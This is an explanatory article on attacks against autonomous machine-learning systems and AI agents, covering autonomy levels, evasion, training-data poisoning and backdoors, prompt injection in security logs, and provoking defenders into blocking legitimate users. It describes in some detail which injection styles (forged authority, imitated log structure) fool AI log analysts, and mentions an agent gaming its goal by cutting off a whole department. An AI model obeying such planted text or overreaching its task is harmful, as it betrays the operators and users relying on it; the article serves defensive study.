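# Machine-learning systems as an attack surface when they are allowed to act on their own

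## What it means to give a learned system authority

A learned decision system is software whose decisions come from a model fitted to data. These systems include classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "fraud" and "not fraud"; trained control policies, which map a situation to an action; and agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools. For a long time most such systems only advised people, but many now also suspend user accounts, restart servers and block payments, often before anyone has looked at the case. An outsider who can influence such a system's inputs may therefore be able to influence its actions without breaking into it.

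### Coded rules and learned decisions

An older login system might contain the rule "lock the account after five wrong passwords." A programmer wrote that rule, anyone with access to the code can read it, and a tester can establish exactly which inputs trigger it. A learned system for the same job starts from records of past logins, each labeled honest or fraudulent. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, which may number in the thousands or billions, until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model takes in the details of a new login (the hour, the country, the type of device) and returns a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision.

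Engineers use a model trained on login records because it can pick up patterns that no programmer thought of. But nobody has specified exactly which logins count as suspicious, and the model has to extrapolate when a login is unlike any in the records. Engineers can measure how often it errs on a sample, but they can't list every input it gets wrong. Coded rules have weaknesses too. If a rule locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows a colleague's username can lock that colleague out. A programmer could foresee this from the code, but the corresponding weakness in a learned model usually comes to light only when somebody searches for it.

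A system that acts runs in a loop: it observes, decides, acts, and then observes the result. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of software that helps to run online services, write an agent's decision step roughly as

*d* ~ π(*B*, *O*, *G*, *K*, *T*, *P*)

where π is the procedure that picks the decision *d*. It draws on the causes now under consideration (*B*), everything observed so far (*O*), a map of which components depend on which (*G*), background knowledge such as manuals (*K*), the available tools (*T*) and the permissions in force (*P*). The decision may be another query, a test, an action, a handover to a person or a stop. If it is an action, it must belong to a separate set of actions that need no new human decision. More observations can make the system surer of its diagnosis, but they cannot enlarge that set.

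The system's actions also affect its later inputs. When a locked-out employee keeps retrying the password, the model may treat the failed logins as further evidence of an attack.

A system's *attack surface* is all the points at which an outsider can influence it or take something from it. In conventional software, these include login pages, upload forms and open network connections. A learned system adds its training data and everything it reads while running. Much of this is *untrusted input*, meaning anything an outsider can write or alter, such as an email from a stranger. Zhao and colleagues also class *telemetry*, the logs, measurements and request traces by which a computer system records its own behavior, as untrusted, because it can carry instructions that change which tools an agent uses. Telemetry looks like inside information because the company's own machines produce it, but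 a log entry for a failed login, for example, may contain a username typed by a stranger.

### Five levels of authority

Zhao and colleagues define autonomy as authority, and rank a system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision. Model size, fluent language and the number of cooperating agents do not affect the rank. One system in their survey, mABC, uses a panel of specialized agents that vote on the cause of a failure, but it ranks near the bottom because it only gives advice. Narya, which predates language-model agents, has far less general ability but far more authority, because it predicts failures, chooses preventive actions on virtual machines from a short list, and carries them out.

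The scale has five levels. Suppose a company uses a model to flag suspicious logins, and it wrongly flags an employee who logged in on a new phone from a hotel abroad.

| Level | What the system may do | The login model | Cost of the wrong flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score, classify or rank the data it receives | Labels the login "suspicious" | One wrong line in a list |
| L1, copilot | Retrieve, explain and recommend | Recommends a lockout | An analyst's time, or a lockout if the analyst agrees too readily |
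| L2, read-only investigator | Choose its own queries, change nothing | Looks up the employee's travel and devices, then reports | The same, with a file of evidence that may make the error more persuasive |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepare a limited action, and carry it out once a person approves | Sets up the lockout and waits for a click | A lockout, if the approver does not check |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Carry out reversible actions that people approved in advance | Locks the account | A lockout every time |

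Suppose the company has 10,000 logins in a day, ten of them by thieves with stolen passwords, and the model flags nine of the thieves and 1 percent of the honest logins. That makes about 109 flags, of which about 100 are wrong. At L0 an analyst has a tedious list to check, but at L4 the same model locks about a hundred of the company's own people out every day. The company should raise the threshold, but then more thieves will get in. A missed thief does about the same harm at any level, except that staff may stop looking for thieves once they believe the system is catching them.

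Companies accept L4 because of its speed. A thief with a working password may do the damage in minutes, well before anyone reads a flag. Microsoft describes a function of its Defender security products that automatically suspends a compromised user account, and another, in preview, that cuts a device off from most of the network when the analysis shows with high confidence that an intruder is using it as a foothold. The isolation has a time limit and applies only to devices involved in the incident. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can enable the account again or release the device after their investigation. Such a lockout is reversible in the sense that L4 requires, although the employee still loses working time.

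An attacker can also cause this mistake on purpose. At L0, making an honest employee's logins look suspicious wastes a minute of an analyst's time. At L4, the same trick disables the employee's account. The attacker has no authority to disable accounts, but the system does, and the attacker can use that authority by supplying the input that triggers it. A few login attempts in the employee's name, from unusual places at unusual hours, might be enough. Accidental errors affect whoever happens to be traveling, but an attacker can choose the victim and the timing, such as administrators during a real break-in or payroll staff on the last day of the month.

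The potential damage depends on how much a system can do before someone must approve further action. One system may lock three accounts before a person has to confirm the next, while another may lock all 5,000 without confirmation. Both are at L4, but they differ greatly in *maximum completed effect*, the most consequential result a system can produce before another independent decision is required. For L4, Zhao and colleagues ask for a fixed range of permitted actions, trials on a small portion of the system first, checks on the outcome and a switch that stops everything. An agent that holds an administrator's password and has no list of permitted actions does not fit anywhere on the scale.

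Their ranking is based on the authority a system exercised when its developers evaluated it, not on what its design would permit. That is sensible for judging claims about performance, but an attacker can use any permission the system holds, including those that never came up in a test. A security assessment should therefore rank a system by its permissions.

### Three sources of harm

The employee in the hotel may have been locked out because of an ordinary error, deliberate manipulation, or a system that exceeded its task with no attacker present. These causes require different remedies, even though the employee experiences the same lockout.

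The case already described, in which a legitimate login happened to resemble a theft, is an ordinary error. Operators can use past data to estimate how often such errors happen, and better data, a different threshold or a quick way to appeal will reduce the harm.

The estimate stops being useful when someone deliberately manipulates the inputs. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent describes logins that nobody designed to fool the model. An attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails and repeats them, so the rate on those inputs may be close to 100 percent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, covers such manipulation in two categories: hostile data, which may reach a model during training or use, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone intentionally built into the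 model.

NIST's remaining category is harm from models that nobody has compromised. The agency's example is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. An agent told to reduce suspicious logins to zero could do so by switching off remote access for the entire sales department. Narrower permissions would prevent this, but better accuracy or an input filter would not, because the agent would have misjudged no login and received nothing from an outsider.

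Evidence on how often this happens is thin. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* describes a briefing by an industry group, the AIUC-1 Consortium. In it, 80 percent of surveyed organizations reported risky behavior by agents, such as unauthorized access to systems, and only 21 percent of executives reported a complete view of what their agents could reach and use. The group promotes a security standard for agents, and "risky behavior" is a broad category, so the first figure in particular deserves caution. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026), a more detached source, notes that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them.

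In practice the three sources can be hard to tell apart. Faked and real travel may leave identical entries in the login records, and an attacker may only nudge an agent toward an excess it was already capable of.

### What organizations delegate in late 2026

In security, automatic containment of the kind Microsoft sells is an ordinary commercial product. Systems have gone further in contests. The finalists in the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, had to work without human interaction. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, produced accepted repairs for 68 percent of those they found, and discovered eighteen previously unknown flaws in real software. Nobody in the contest depended on the repaired programs, so the results are stronger evidence that the systems are capable than that they should be given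 authority. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, released joint guidance on agents. TechInformed reports that it advises organizations to withhold broad or unrestricted access and to begin with low-risk tasks.

In published work on IT operations, only two of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited changed anything in a service by themselves. Neither had a controlled comparison showing that a live service recovered better as a result. Narya has such a comparison, over fifteen months, and the survey credits its narrow range of actions. The audit covers systems that researchers had described in print up to August 2026, and companies may delegate more in private.

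The best figures come from finance, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown for the 105 firms that answered in full. Eighty percent had deployed agents, and 80 percent used them to support decisions. Only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. No more than 9 percent let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to in the coming year.

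The 2 percent figure that made the headlines is a poor measure of how many firms let agents act. Forty-six percent had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22 percent had agents that need human approval for certain actions only. On Zhao and colleagues' scale, an agent that acts within predefined rules could already be at L4, provided its actions are reversible. The 2 percent, from 2026, also cannot be compared with the regulators' 2024 survey to show a trend in full autonomy, because it is a share of firms and covers only agents. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that about one in 50 of all AI use cases in the 2024 survey were capable of "fully autonomous decision-making", and most of the use cases surveyed were of low importance to the business.

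JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, some of the largest trading houses, still do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese-language article of 13 November that draws on the Financial Times. Regulators expect this to change. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central bankers' forum in Sintra that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as reported in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

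## How attackers corrupt a learned decision

Suppose a thief has the password of an employee at the company with the login model. The thief could log in during office hours, through a connection in the employee's home city, so that the model scores the login as honest. This is *evasion*, which means shaping an input so that a model in use misclassifies it. A more patient thief could first spend several weeks making harmless logins from a new laptop. If nobody reports them, the company will label them honest, and the next version of the model will learn to treat the laptop as normal. Corrupting a model's training data like this is called *poisoning*.

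If the company also has an agent that investigates flagged logins, the thief could type a sentence into the username field telling the agent to close the case. The agent should treat that field only as data, and if it obeys the sentence, the thief has carried out a *prompt injection*. The faked login attempts described earlier, which get an honest employee locked out, are *false evidence*, fabricated information that leads a system to take a harmful action while following its own rules.

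| Attack | Where the attacker writes | When | Access needed | Would a model that follows its rules perfectly resist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The attacker's own file, payment or login | At the time of use | A way to submit inputs; seeing the decisions helps | No, because the learned rule is wrong for that input |
| Poisoning | The data the model learns from | Before training or between retrainings | A way to get records or documents into that data | No, because the attacker helped to shape the rule |
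| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads while it works | At the time of use, though the text may have waited for months | A way to write to a page, message or field the model will read | Yes, if its rules forbid taking orders from such text |
| False evidence | A source the system consults for facts | At the time of use | A way to write to that source, or to stage the events it records | No, because the rules themselves lead to the harm |

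Most of the attacks on agents covered in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) succeed with black-box access, in which the attacker can only send queries and watch the results. The survey distinguishes this from gray-box access, which adds partial knowledge such as the agent's standing instructions, and white-box access, which includes the model's internal numbers.

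### Altered inputs that still work

Let *f* be the model and *x* the input the attacker would have liked to use. Let *W*(*x*) be the set of altered versions of *x* that still do what the attacker wants. Evasion means finding an *x′* such that

*f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *x′* ∈ *W*(*x*)

A successful attack changes the model's decision while keeping the input useful to the attacker. The attacker usually needs a particular decision, such as "honest," and has limited resources for finding an input that produces it.

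In research on images, the second condition is usually that the change must be small, so that a person still sees the same picture. For malware, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the file will still work. A malicious file can double in length and still run if the added part never executes, while one changed byte in the wrong place can stop it from running. The detector also bases its decision on a list of measurements, such as the file's length and the contents of its header, rather than on the file itself. An attacker may be able to calculate which measurements would pass, but must then produce a real program that has those measurements and still steals passwords. Some measurements, like header fields, are easy to change, but the order of a program's steps is much harder to change without breaking the program.

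The same goes for payments. A fraud model may well pass a one-cent transfer, but such a transfer is useless to a thief. The payee must exist, the account must hold the money, and the bank must be able to carry out the order. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial models, adds that altered company reports must stay consistent with accounting rules, and that attackers can often change only a few entries. A security test that ignores such limits will count attacks that could not work with real payments. But a test that allows only tiny changes will miss attacks that rely on the long, useless padding a malware author is free to add.

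Attackers can search for a suitable *x′* even when they cannot see inside the model. They can build a substitute for the same task, find inputs that it misclassifies, and try those on the real model. Zeng and colleagues explain that this works to the extent that the two models separate "fraud" from "not fraud" in similar places. Making the classifier follow its learned rule more strictly would not help, because it already applies that rule exactly and the attacker is looking for inputs for which the rule gives the wrong answer.

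### How few poisoned documents suffice

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the training data an attacker controls, with 0.1 percent as a typical figure. In a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that share would be roughly 155,000 documents of the size used in the experiment below. Larger models therefore looked safer, because they are trained on more data.

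In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They aimed to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

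The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and the poisoned models showed rises of more than 200. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. There the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and a hundredfold increase in clean examples hardly weakened it.

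That backdoor produced only gibberish, which is a nuisance but not a dangerous decision, and the study did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps. They poisoned 0.1 percent of a training set of 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn the resulting models into command-line agents. The backdoor made the agents issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, so a user could activate the backdoor with an ordinary request. For 92.7 percent of such requests, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries. It never did so on a standard set of 300 requests without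 the trigger. The poisoned models' scores on general ability tests stayed within one point of a clean model's, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

Implanting a simple behavior seems to take very few documents, but implanting a reliable harmful action has so far taken many more. The 0.1 percent in the second study amounts to about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used a rarer trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4 percent of requests, in a single training run. Together, these results do not show that 250 documents can take over an agent.

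An outsider can feasibly get documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that attackers could plant text through public discussion interfaces on other people's websites, and developed a way to estimate how much of it survives developers' filtering. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the price of poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a well-known collection of captioned images, at about $60. Outsiders have a more direct route when a company retrains a fraud or login model on its own records, because their behavior becomes training data without being collected from the web.

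### Obeying a text and believing it

A language model usually receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Developers train it to prioritize the operator's instructions, but it can still treat a sentence in an email or a web page as an instruction. Prompt injection depends on this weakness, so a model that never followed instructions in such material would be immune to it.

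Current models fall short of this even when they can recognize the attack. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models on *BrowseSafe++*, a collection of injections found mostly on real websites. Each model saw the same pages in two separate tests, one asking whether the page contained an injection and the other asking the model to carry out a user's task. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the detection test. Teaching models to recognize injections is therefore not enough to ensure that they ignore them.

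An attacker can supply false evidence and rely on the system to draw its usual conclusion. Such evidence contains no instructions for the system to refuse or for a filter to find. For example, an attacker might stage a series of failed logins from abroad, which is the kind of data a login model should read. Forged entries in security logs, misleading telemetry and fake news that sets off a trade work the same way.

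Published work does not always use these names in the same way. In an attack called PoisonedRAG, the attacker adds documents to a library that a language model searches before it answers. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, five documents per question were enough to produce the attacker's answer more than 90 percent of the time. Despite its name, PoisonedRAG does not affect the model's training, because the model only reads the documents when it answers. The attack is false evidence if the documents contain false statements, and prompt injection if they contain instructions. The distinction shows where to make repairs, since removing the five documents would end the attack but cleaning the training data would have no effect on it.

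### Average accuracy and repeated tries

A model's accuracy on a sample of ordinary cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on inputs that an attacker has picked, as the login model's false-alarm rate showed. Attackers can also usually try again after a failure.

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the tries are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

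1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each try has a *p* = 5 percent chance of success and the attacker makes *n* = 50 tries, the chance that every try fails is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 92 percent. Even 14 tries give the attacker better than even odds of getting past a defense that stops 95 percent of attempts. To keep the attacker's chance below 5 percent over 50 tries, the defense would have to stop about 99.9 percent of them.

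The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another, which is a strong assumption here. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts. A defender who blocks the sender after three failures limits *n* to three. Resending the same file to a classifier that always gives it the same answer counts as only one try.

Differences between targets also affect how much an attacker gains by trying again. Suppose one target in ten gives way half the time and the other nine never do. The average success rate is 5 percent, but after 50 tries on each target only about 10 percent will have given way, compared with 92 percent if every target had a 5 percent chance on each try. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the largest agent issued the planted command on 1.8 percent of single tries with the rarer trigger. If every request had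 carried that same chance on each try, about 44 percent would have produced the command within 32 attempts, but the measured figure was 10.5 percent. Most requests seem to have been nearly immune, while a few produced the command repeatedly.

The same caution applies to defenders who put two checks in a row. If each check misses 5 percent of attacks, only 0.25 percent get past both when the misses are independent, but 5 percent still get through when both checks miss exactly the same attacks. Ghanem gives the general formula for a builder who makes a mistake and a tester who overlooks it. The chance of both is the product of their average rates plus the covariance between them, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both.

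Chen and colleagues' results let us compare the formula with an attacker who learns. They ran 1,024 tasks against each of seven models, starting with an unmodified injection they had found on a website. If it failed, an automated attacker revised it and tried again, up to a total of 64 attempts. The attack success rate below is the share of tasks in which the attacker reached the goal. The middle column shows the rate the formula gives for 64 independent attempts, each as likely to succeed as the first.

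| Target model | First try | 64 independent tries (calculated) | Up to 64 revised tries (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 32% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 73% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93% | 94% |

The formula's estimate is too low for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 and far too high for Claude Sonnet 5. The first-try score also ranks the models in the wrong order, which is a bigger problem for anyone choosing between them. GPT-5.5 looked about four times as safe as Claude Sonnet 5 on the first try but was about half as safe against a persistent attacker.

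How often attacks succeed also depends on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempted attacks succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6 percent. A buyer can learn little from just one of these figures, and should ask how many attempts the testers made and whether they could adapt their attacks.

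### Penetration without a break-in

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report what they reached, such as an administrator's account or a customer database. None of the attacks on the login model requires breaking into a computer this way. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) therefore defines penetration as finding a workable way to make a system's learned part behave so that an operational objective fails, under stated assumptions about what the attacker can do. An operational objective is an outcome or limit that the system should preserve even under attack.

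The main example is an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in material the assistant will later retrieve, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident, so no analyst sees it. The system has failed at its job, even though the attacker stole no password and changed no database. To distinguish an attack from an ordinary mistake, a tester has to show a route the attacker could really use, the behavior it produced and the objective that behavior violated. Because a model may respond differently each time, the tester should also report the number of trials and the success rate.

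A harder case is a system that works as designed on false input, as when an attacker fakes suspicious logins to get an employee locked out. This is feasible because anyone can type into a login page and the lockout depends on a learned score. Whether the system was penetrated depends on how the company wrote its objective. The system failed if the objective was to keep thieves out and let employees work, but not if it was to lock every account that receives suspicious logins.

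The second reading fits the proposal better, since Allahbakhsh and colleagues ask for objectives that describe what the system is for and that hold under attack. It is also more sensible, because the employee is locked out, as the attacker wanted. But the verdict does not point to a fault in the model, which judged the logins correctly, so retraining it would waste time. The company would have to check with a source the attacker cannot write to, or limit what the system can do based on login attempts alone.

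The proposal also allows objectives in the form of thresholds, which need care. "Lock out no more than 1 percent of employees a day" is a reasonable target for ordinary errors, but an attacker who locks out only the administrator on duty would stay well within it. Objectives for a security test have to cover the particular people and events an attacker would choose. The company should set them before the test, because otherwise someone could declare almost any bad result a penetration afterward.

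### Would better models solve the problem?

There is evidence that models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection by Gray Swan, which runs public attack competitions. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that fewer than 1 percent of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

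The DeepMind researchers then tested several models against stronger automated attackers in 100 scenarios. When the strongest attacker was limited to 150 attempts, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted it in 3 percent of the scenarios and the newer Gemini 4 Argon in 87 percent. Gemini 4 Argon's figure fell to 66 percent when the attacker could use its full budget of 320 attempts. Three weaker attackers failed against Gemini 4 Argon in every scenario within 150 attempts. The attacker that succeeded was Gemini 4 Argon itself, so better models strengthen attacks as well as defenses.

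These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model and used mostly harmless goals, which a model is less likely to flag as suspicious. Progress is also uneven. In the benchmark study *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 26.3 percent of runs against GPT-5, 12.6 percent against the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4 percent against the small GPT-5-Nano. Attacks on a weak model may sometimes fail because it cannot carry out the attacker's instructions. Still, prompt injection is the attack that better models could in principle eliminate, since it depends on the model breaking a rule.

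Better models and measurements can only partly prevent evasion. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes for attackers to find, and better measurements may expose a disguised login. But if a thief's login matches the employee's in everything the system records, no model can use those records to tell them apart.

More capable models may even be more vulnerable to poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the agent had 32 tries at each request. The share of requests on which it issued the planted command at least once rose with model size, from 13 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 52 percent at 1.7 billion and 93 percent at 4 billion. Nothing in the results suggests that a larger model would notice that its training data had been altered. Nobody has run the experiment on models as large as today's leading ones, so it is unknown whether the trend continues.

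Better reasoning helps an agent against false evidence only when the evidence contradicts something else the agent can read. Suppose an attacker fakes foreign logins to an employee's account. If the employee was in the office when the logins began, a capable agent with access to the door records might notice the contradiction. But if the employee really is traveling and nothing the agent can read contradicts the logins, even a perfect reasoner with orders to lock suspicious accounts will lock this one.

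## Security operations: defenders that read what attackers write

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers for signs of intrusion. Programs on laptops, servers and network equipment send records of their activity to a central database, usually called a SIEM (security information and event management system). Detection software searches the database and raises an alert when something looks wrong, such as a program encrypting hundreds of files. Junior analysts then triage each alert, either closing it as harmless or escalating it to a more experienced colleague. If the alert is genuine, the team contains the intrusion by blocking an address, isolating a machine or disabling an account.

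Companies are now automating triage, containment and the writing of incident summaries. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that triage absorbs most of the alert volume, and tests agents that start from one alert and search a live SIEM for evidence before they decide. Nobody looks at a closed alert again, so one wrong closure may be enough to let an intruder go unnoticed. The authority to close alerts is easy to underrate because closing one changes nothing on the network.

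Intruders write part of the evidence that a security operations center (SOC) examines. Anyone who visits a website sends it a page address, the name of a browser and perhaps some form data, and can put any text in those fields. The web server records them unchanged because analysts need to see exactly what arrived. Logs also record attempted usernames and the domain names that a compromised machine looks up, which an attacker can choose too. In most prompt injections the attacker has to plant text somewhere and hope that a model reads it, but in a SOC the defender's own equipment collects the text. The more suspicious a request looks, the more likely a model is to read it.

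### Instructions inside the evidence

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often such text changes a model's verdict. They generated artificial logs of common attacks, such as attempts to slip database commands into a web form. They then planted a message in one field of each malicious log and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The attacker they assume can send traffic to public servers but has no password or access to the internal network, and does not know the model's exact instructions.

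They tried four classes of message:

- A *direct override* tells the model to ignore its instructions.
- *Forged authority* pretends that an administrator has already approved the entry.
- *Imitated structure* copies the format around the log, for example by faking the end of the log and adding a finished verdict.
- A *fake encoding* makes an override look like machine-generated text.

The model had to label a log, summarize it, or recommend a response. An attack succeeded if the model labeled a malicious log benign, wrote a summary that omitted or downplayed the attack, or recommended doing nothing. Without any defense, the program pasted the log fields straight into the model's input. One defense put each field between tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. A second added a filter to this, which removed suspicious phrases. A third used the tags without the filter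 but allowed only fixed outputs, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations. The experiment had 48 conditions in total, with 120 malicious logs in each.

The table gives the success rate without any defense and, after the arrow, with fixed outputs.

| Planted message | Label | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
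| Forged authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitated structure | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Fake encoding | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 26.6 percent without defenses to 17.3 percent with tags, 13.2 percent with the filter and 11.8 percent with fixed outputs. These averages understate the risk because half of the attacks were overrides and fake encodings, which rarely or never worked. An attacker who used only forged authority and imitated structure would have succeeded about 50 percent of the time without defenses and about 24 percent of the time with fixed outputs.

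The defense with the best average did worse against forged authority than tags alone. With only tags, forged authority got 15 percent of malicious logs labeled benign. When the researchers also restricted the model to fixed outputs, the figure rose to 33 percent, a larger gap than chance would normally produce with 120 logs. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forged claim can tip the decision when the model chooses between two answers, but their setup offered three labels, so the cause remains unclear.

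Direct overrides probably failed because developers train models against that familiar wording. An overt command in a browser field may have helped the model recognize the attack, since legitimate browsers don't send commands there. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier published results, and it predicted that overrides would suppress 92 percent of malicious logs when no defenses were in place. A company that tests its tools with the best-known phrases could conclude that they are safe while learning almost nothing about how they handle forged authority.

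Imitated structure succeeded in 96 percent of undefended summaries, but the model almost never explicitly called the activity "benign." It left the attack out, softened the description or concluded that nobody needed to act. These failures are hard to monitor because software that searches summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

The study tested one small, older model on artificial logs. Real logging systems cut long fields short and rewrite some characters, which could spoil a planted message or make it more effective. The attacker had no chance to revise a message after a failure. The model had no tools, so it could neither act on a wrong verdict nor look for evidence against it. A model with search tools might find that evidence, but it would also read more text written by the attacker.

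### Other models and real malware

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested a wider range of models and got more varied results. Shah planted commands in cloud logs for agents that debug software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued the planted command in none of its trials, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2 percent. Although debugging agents are not SOC analysts, one result closely matches Pandey and Bhujang's. GPT-4o resisted an obvious override in all five trials, but in all five it obeyed a command that cited a made-up company procedure.

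The number of logs a model reads at once also affects whether an attack succeeds. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested five small open models that summarized web logs, using a planted message meant to get the attacker's email address into the summary as a contact for the incident. The attack succeeded in 16.1 percent of 2,250 runs. With one poisoned log among ten, it succeeded 60.4 percent of the time. With one among 50, it never succeeded, although the model received the poisoned log in every run. With one among 100, the search step that selects logs for the model never picked the poisoned one, so that condition did not test the models' resistance. Larger batches may not protect a SOC during an investigation, because an analyst narrows the search to a few suspicious entries, and the intruder's requests will be among them.

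Commercial products have the same vulnerability. The security company LevelBlue demonstrated an injection attack on a Microsoft product through Windows event logs, and Microsoft judged that the problem did not meet its threshold for an immediate fix.

Malware authors have started to use the technique too. In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a prototype containing a direct command to override the instructions of any model that analyzed it, and showed that the command failed against some models. A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* described macOS malware that contains 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI triage tool abort or refuse its analysis. SentinelLABS attributes the malware with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. Two samples are too few to establish a trend, but given Pandey and Bhujang's results, an attacker who had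 tested both methods would be expected to switch from a direct command to fake system messages.

### Provoking a defender into blocking the wrong target

An outsider can also try to cause the opposite mistake, making an automatic defender block honest users or a service the company needs. Suppose a web shop receives payment confirmations from its payment provider. The shop's server sits behind a relay and logs the sender address that the relay passes along, but the relay is badly configured and lets senders fill in that address themselves. An attacker sends 20 crude break-in attempts, all under the payment provider's address. The defender detects 20 attacks from one address and blocks it for an hour. If the shop takes 300 orders an hour, 300 customers get no confirmation.

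This is false evidence, like the faked logins that lock out an employee, so a filter for prompt injection would not catch it. A more accurate detector would not help either, because the attacks are real even though their source address is false, and the attacker can make them blatant enough to pass any confidence threshold.

Making blocks expire gives less protection than it seems to. If *n* requests trigger a block that lasts *T* minutes, the attacker needs 60*n*/*T* requests an hour to keep the provider blocked permanently. With *n* = 20 and *T* = 60, that is 20 requests an hour. Cutting the block to five minutes raises the number to 240, which any laptop can send. Expiry limits the harm from an accidental block, but an attacker who provoked a block can provoke another when it expires, so a person should decide whether to block the same address a second time. The shop could also forbid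 the defender to block the provider at all, which would end this attack but give more time to an intruder who really had taken over the provider's server.

An attacker can sometimes get other people blocked without a faulty relay. Mobile networks and large offices often put many people behind a single internet address, so anyone on such a network can misbehave until a defender blocks everyone who shares the address.

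Researchers have more often described than measured the danger that an attacker will provoke a learned defender into blocking legitimate activity. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) list this among an attacker's goals and call the result a self-inflicted denial of service. In *SecODD*, a proposal for limits on automatic defense, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) imagine a defender that mistakes an approved bulk migration of files for ransomware and cuts off a server that customers depend on. Their case has no attacker, but an intruder with permission to rename files could trigger the same mistake. Well-documented incidents of such attacks seem to be lacking, but this is weak reassurance because a victim could easily record one as an ordinary false alarm.

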